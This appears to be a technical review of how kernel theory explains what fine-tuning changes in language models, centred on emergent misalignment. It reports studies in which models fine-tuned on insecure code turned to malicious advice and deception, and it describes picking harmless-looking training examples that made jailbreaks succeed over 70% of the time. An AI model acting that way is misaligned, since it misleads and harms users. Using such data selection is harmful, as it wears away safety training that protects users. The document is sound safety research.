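Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that simplicity can favor the wrong goal even when the training data do separate it from the right one. They use the local learning coefficient μ, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory. Suppose a shortcut has a slightly higher average loss than the intended solution, by Δℓ, but a coefficient that is lower by Δμ. With n examples, the log of the odds in favor of the shortcut is approximately

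Δμ log n − nΔℓ.

If Δℓ = 0.001 and Δμ = 10, Bayesian inference favors the shortcut until there are about 117,000 examples. Δℓ is small when varied levels are rare, because an agent that fails only on those levels has almost the same average loss as one that pursues the intended goal.

The formula is for Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers learning linear regression approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one with lower loss. But there the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one had memorized the training tasks. The argument that simplicity works against alignment depends on human values being more complex than the shortcuts that imitate them. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the coefficient of either.

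## Language models that change outside the topic they were fine-tuned on

The CoinRun agent started from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on others, and a kernel gives a way to calculate where the changes should spread. But a network with a fixed kernel gains almost nothing from pretraining, which is a basic objection to using kernel theory here.

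### The feature-learning objection

The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that hidden units hardly change during training in the infinite-width limit, so none learns to detect curves, grammar or cats. In that limit, pretraining can help with a new task only by changing the function that fine-tuning starts from.

This kind of transfer is weak and can do harm. Suppose the network learned a function g in pretraining, and the correct function for the new task is −g. At inputs with no similarity to the new training examples, the network still outputs g, so its squared error is 4g². An untrained network that output zero would have a squared error of g². A network with useful features could solve the new task by reversing the sign of its last layer.

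One commenter replied that combinations of hidden units could still change noticeably even if single units didn't. The post's author agreed that some combinations do, but pointed out that the kernel, which determines all later learning, doesn't change.

The objection is correct for the kernel of a randomly initialized network, but the empirical NTK of the pretrained model is a better choice for fine-tuning. The gradient of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation of the hidden unit which that weight multiplies. So if pretraining has produced a unit that detects a negative tone, two reviews that activate it are similar under this kernel. In that case the network learned the feature before fine-tuning began, and a fixed kernel may describe the fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on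 image recognition in which kernel regression with a pretrained network's NTK came within six percentage points of actual fine-tuning.

### What one training step does elsewhere

The training equation in the first section already links an error at one input to changes at others. For a single small step on the input x, with learning rate η and any loss ℓ, it becomes a first-order rule for the output at another input x′:

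change in f(x′) ≈ −η (∂ℓ/∂f) Θ(x′, x).

Here ∂ℓ/∂f measures the error at x. The rule holds for any network at its current weights, but forecasting many steps at once requires the kernel to stay fixed.

A language model has an output score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The error is then a list of the model's probabilities for each token, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the correct token. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, the model gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% at x, and A is correct. The errors are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If η times the kernel is 0.5 between each answer and itself and zero between different answers, the scores at x′ change by 0.4, −0.25 and −0.15. If the probabilities at x′ are 10%, 60% and 30% before this change, A's probability rises to 17%.

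Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), demonstrates the rule on handwritten digits. One step of training on a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, and had almost no effect on its answer for a 0. Similarity under the kernel is less intuitive for language. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that two texts written by the same model could be very similar under its kernel even if they were unrelated. Fine-tuning on the answer to one question also kept raising the probability that the model would give that answer to a different question, which they suggest might cause hallucination.

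### How well fine-tuning follows the kernel

Malladi's group tested the small language model RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 of them, kernel regression with the empirical NTK performed about as well as fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on four tasks with 64 examples per label.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
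| Sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

Similar accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning worked like kernel regression, so they also checked whether the linear approximation held and whether the kernel stayed fixed. Eight of the 12 tasks passed both checks, but the standard was loose because the linear approximation only had to achieve half the improvement that fine-tuning did.

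The wording of the task also mattered. When the researchers phrased it as a blank to fill in, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a review, the kernel came within about 3 points of fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was otherwise up to 16. According to their theory, this is because a pretrained model that can already nearly do the task needs only a small adjustment, which keeps it close to the linear approximation. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task.

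Later tests on larger models found fairly stable kernels. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel's size changed during fine-tuning, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels could exceed 0.99. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a median alignment of 0.98 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on yes-or-no questions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a pretrained transformer's kernel stays stable if the network is wide enough.

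Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99, the part of the new kernel that isn't a multiple of the old one is √(1 − 0.99²), or 14%, of the new kernel's size. At 0.98 it is 20%. This change may not matter for accuracy on the task itself, where the similarities between examples are large, but it could matter a great deal for effects on other subjects, where the original similarities may be much smaller than 14%.

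Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning isn't always close to linear. They penalize the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones, which keeps that distance below a fixed limit however long training lasts. But their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation still grows with training time and covers only the training inputs.

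Ren's thesis relies on the weaker assumption that the ranking of an example's effects on other inputs stays roughly stable. In the digit experiment, the kernel's size changed a lot during training, but these rankings mostly stayed the same. A stable ranking would be enough to predict which subjects fine-tuning affects most, but not how much it affects them.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

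Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws that the requests hadn't asked for. The models then gave harmful answers, including malicious advice and deception, to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

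In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code in general doesn't explain it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes didn't have the effect either. The first-order rule allows for this second result in two ways. The request makes insecure code more expected, so the model's error is smaller, and it also changes the gradients.

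Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found the effect with other training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and had another language model score its answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. Its answers averaged 48 on Betley's questions and 68 on a large set of ordinary user questions. Fine-tuning on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum also caused some misalignment, even with the most up-voted answers, though the most down-voted ones caused more. Some of the change may therefore come from the model losing its earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

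### Looking for the link in the gradients

Comparing gradients would directly test whether the first-order rule explains emergent misalignment. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example and h the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer. One training step on the example with learning rate η lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about η g · h, so a positive product makes that answer more probable. If the rule explains emergent misalignment, g · h should tend to be larger for insecure code than for secure code.

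Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ran a version of this test with compressed gradients from each model's last four blocks. They used Betley's 6,000 insecure examples, 6,000 matched secure ones, and harmful answers from two models trained on the insecure code. The table shows how often a random insecure example had a higher similarity to the harmful answers than a random secure example did, with 0.5 expected by chance.

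| Model that computed the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

With this many examples and a fixed set of harmful answers, chance would rarely move the figure more than 0.01 from 0.5. The initial Qwen model therefore had a real but weak signal in the right direction. For Mistral the signal was in the wrong direction, so someone relying on it would have expected secure code to do more to encourage harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship doesn't appear until after the model has become misaligned.

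Even the high figure for the fine-tuned Mistral model is hard to interpret. That model had already learned to write insecure code, so training it on a secure example would partly undo the fine-tuning and might make harmful answers less likely. This would lower the similarity for secure code and could produce a high figure without explaining how the misalignment arose. The result also depends on the model, as the figure was 0.247 when the gradients for Mistral's harmful answers were computed with the fine-tuned Qwen model. The compression, or the restriction to the last four blocks, may also have hidden a signal in the initial models.

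Initial gradients were much more useful for predicting a different kind of harm. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model easier to jailbreak, or trick with a prompt into complying with harmful requests. According to Reddy's group, Luxi He and colleagues picked 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. Attacks succeeded over 70% of the time after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random ones.

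Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to make training data safer. They started with a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They computed the gradients with a small Qwen model that hadn't been trained on the data. The table gives the success rate of one standard attack on models trained on the remaining data.

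| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model that reads the text | Filtered by gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

This prediction was made in advance, and it carried over from one model to others. But the filter was imperfect at detecting bad examples. It removed about 40% of two subsets built around harmful requests, including some refusals. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and harmful answers is less direct than the one their filter relies on, so it depends more on the particular model and its stage of training.

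### Activations before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, some questions drew much more harmful answers than others. They tried to predict these differences from the original model's activations instead of its gradients. They recorded the activations on each question, before the model answered, and fitted a linear regression from these to the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

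The regression predicts which questions get harmful answers, given that some do. It needs scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it couldn't have predicted that training on insecure code would affect other subjects at all. Some questions may also get harmful answers from almost any model. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated at about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training.

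They also made a measurement closer to a kernel prediction, comparing how fine-tuning shifted the activations on the training prompts and on the test questions. The shifts were similar, and the similarity was greater for questions whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in the shifts' similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer it accounted for only 26%. The original overlap therefore predicted which questions' activations would shift like those of the training prompts, as a kernel would suggest, but not whether the shift would be harmful.

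### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A small kernel model shows how narrow training could have broad effects. Suppose two prompts have a similarity of b + n if they are on the same subject and b if they aren't. Fine-tuning on code raises some measure of harmfulness from 0 to 1 on code prompts. Kernel regression then predicts that it rises on every other subject to

b/(b + n).

With b = 4 and n = 1, the rise elsewhere is 0.8. The model could also become harmful only on code, but the squared norm of that solution is 1/n = 1, compared with 1/b = 0.25 for becoming equally harmful on everything. Kernel regression would learn the narrow solution only if the training data also included other subjects on which the model had to stay harmless.

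Soligo and colleagues found something similar in actual language models in 2026. They showed that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one, as both Zhang's and Reddy's groups report. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reach a better solution by varying the learning-rate schedule, but lower training loss generally went with more misalignment. On sets of at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with higher loss. Ordinary training doesn't seem to reach a narrow solution by chance, though a stronger intervention than changing the schedule might.

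The kernel model can be used to forecast only if someone can measure b before fine-tuning. Reddy's test on the initial models comes closest to this, and the link was slightly positive for one model and negative for the other. The preference for the broad solution is therefore consistent with the kernel account, but this doesn't confirm that the initial kernel would have predicted it.

### A kernel account of losing and regaining alignment

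Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the first-order rule to derive how fine-tuning changes a model's alignment score, the probability that its answer is acceptable. The error term in the rule is the difference between the distribution of the training data and the model's current predictions, and they treat these two parts separately. The training data contribute a "driving force", and the current predictions contribute a "rebound force" that tends to reverse whichever behavior the model has learned.

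In the simplest case, where each token is similar only to itself, the rebound from an aligned state is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens in aligned answers. For the first word, this sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely first words. The theory therefore predicts that safety training on repetitive answers is easier to undo. Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety data sets, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on more repetitive data lost their safety faster, even when the second round of training had nothing to do with safety.

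Researchers also fine-tuned models on misaligned answers and then on benign ones. A few steps of benign training removed most of the misalignment. With further training, it came back faster in models that had trained longer on the misaligned answers, even among models that had returned to about the same score after the benign training. A model's current answers are therefore an incomplete guide to how it will respond to further training.

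Like Ren's thesis, the derivation assumes that the relative similarities in the kernel stay roughly stable. Reddy's results make this doubtful for the link between code and harmful answers, since the figure for Mistral rose from 0.431 to 0.865. That figure also reflects changes in the model's errors, so it doesn't measure the kernel directly. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure their two forces in models of this size, and they describe the experiments as consistent with the theory. The theory also takes the kernel as given, so it doesn't explain why code and life advice are linked.

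### Personas and shared directions

Other accounts start from features inside the network. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models before and after fine-tuning and found "misaligned persona" features that could be used to predict and control emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets converge on a shared direction in activation space. On these accounts, the pretrained model has already learned to imitate many kinds of characters, and the easiest way for it to produce insecure code without being asked is to become more like a malicious character.

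So far these accounts explain more about emergent misalignment than the kernel does. They identify what code and harmful advice have in common, and researchers can change the persona features and see the behavior change. In Reddy's test, the initial kernel gave little or no warning, and a clearer signal appeared only after the misalignment had occurred. But researchers found the persona features by examining models that were already misaligned too, so neither approach predicted the original result.

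The two approaches are compatible. A persona feature that affects answers on every subject would add a shared term to the kernel, like b in the small model. Such a feature might also explain why the initial kernel misses the effect. Suppose the feature acts through two weights in sequence, u and v, and contributes uv to the output. The gradients for these weights are v and u, so the feature adds u² + v² to the similarity of any two prompts that involve it. If fine-tuning increases both weights from 0.1 to 1, this term grows from 0.02 to 2. The persona would then add very little to the kernel until training had begun to strengthen it. This explanation is speculative, but it could be tested by measuring the similarity between insecure code and harmful answers repeatedly during the first steps of fine-tuning, before any harmful answers appear.
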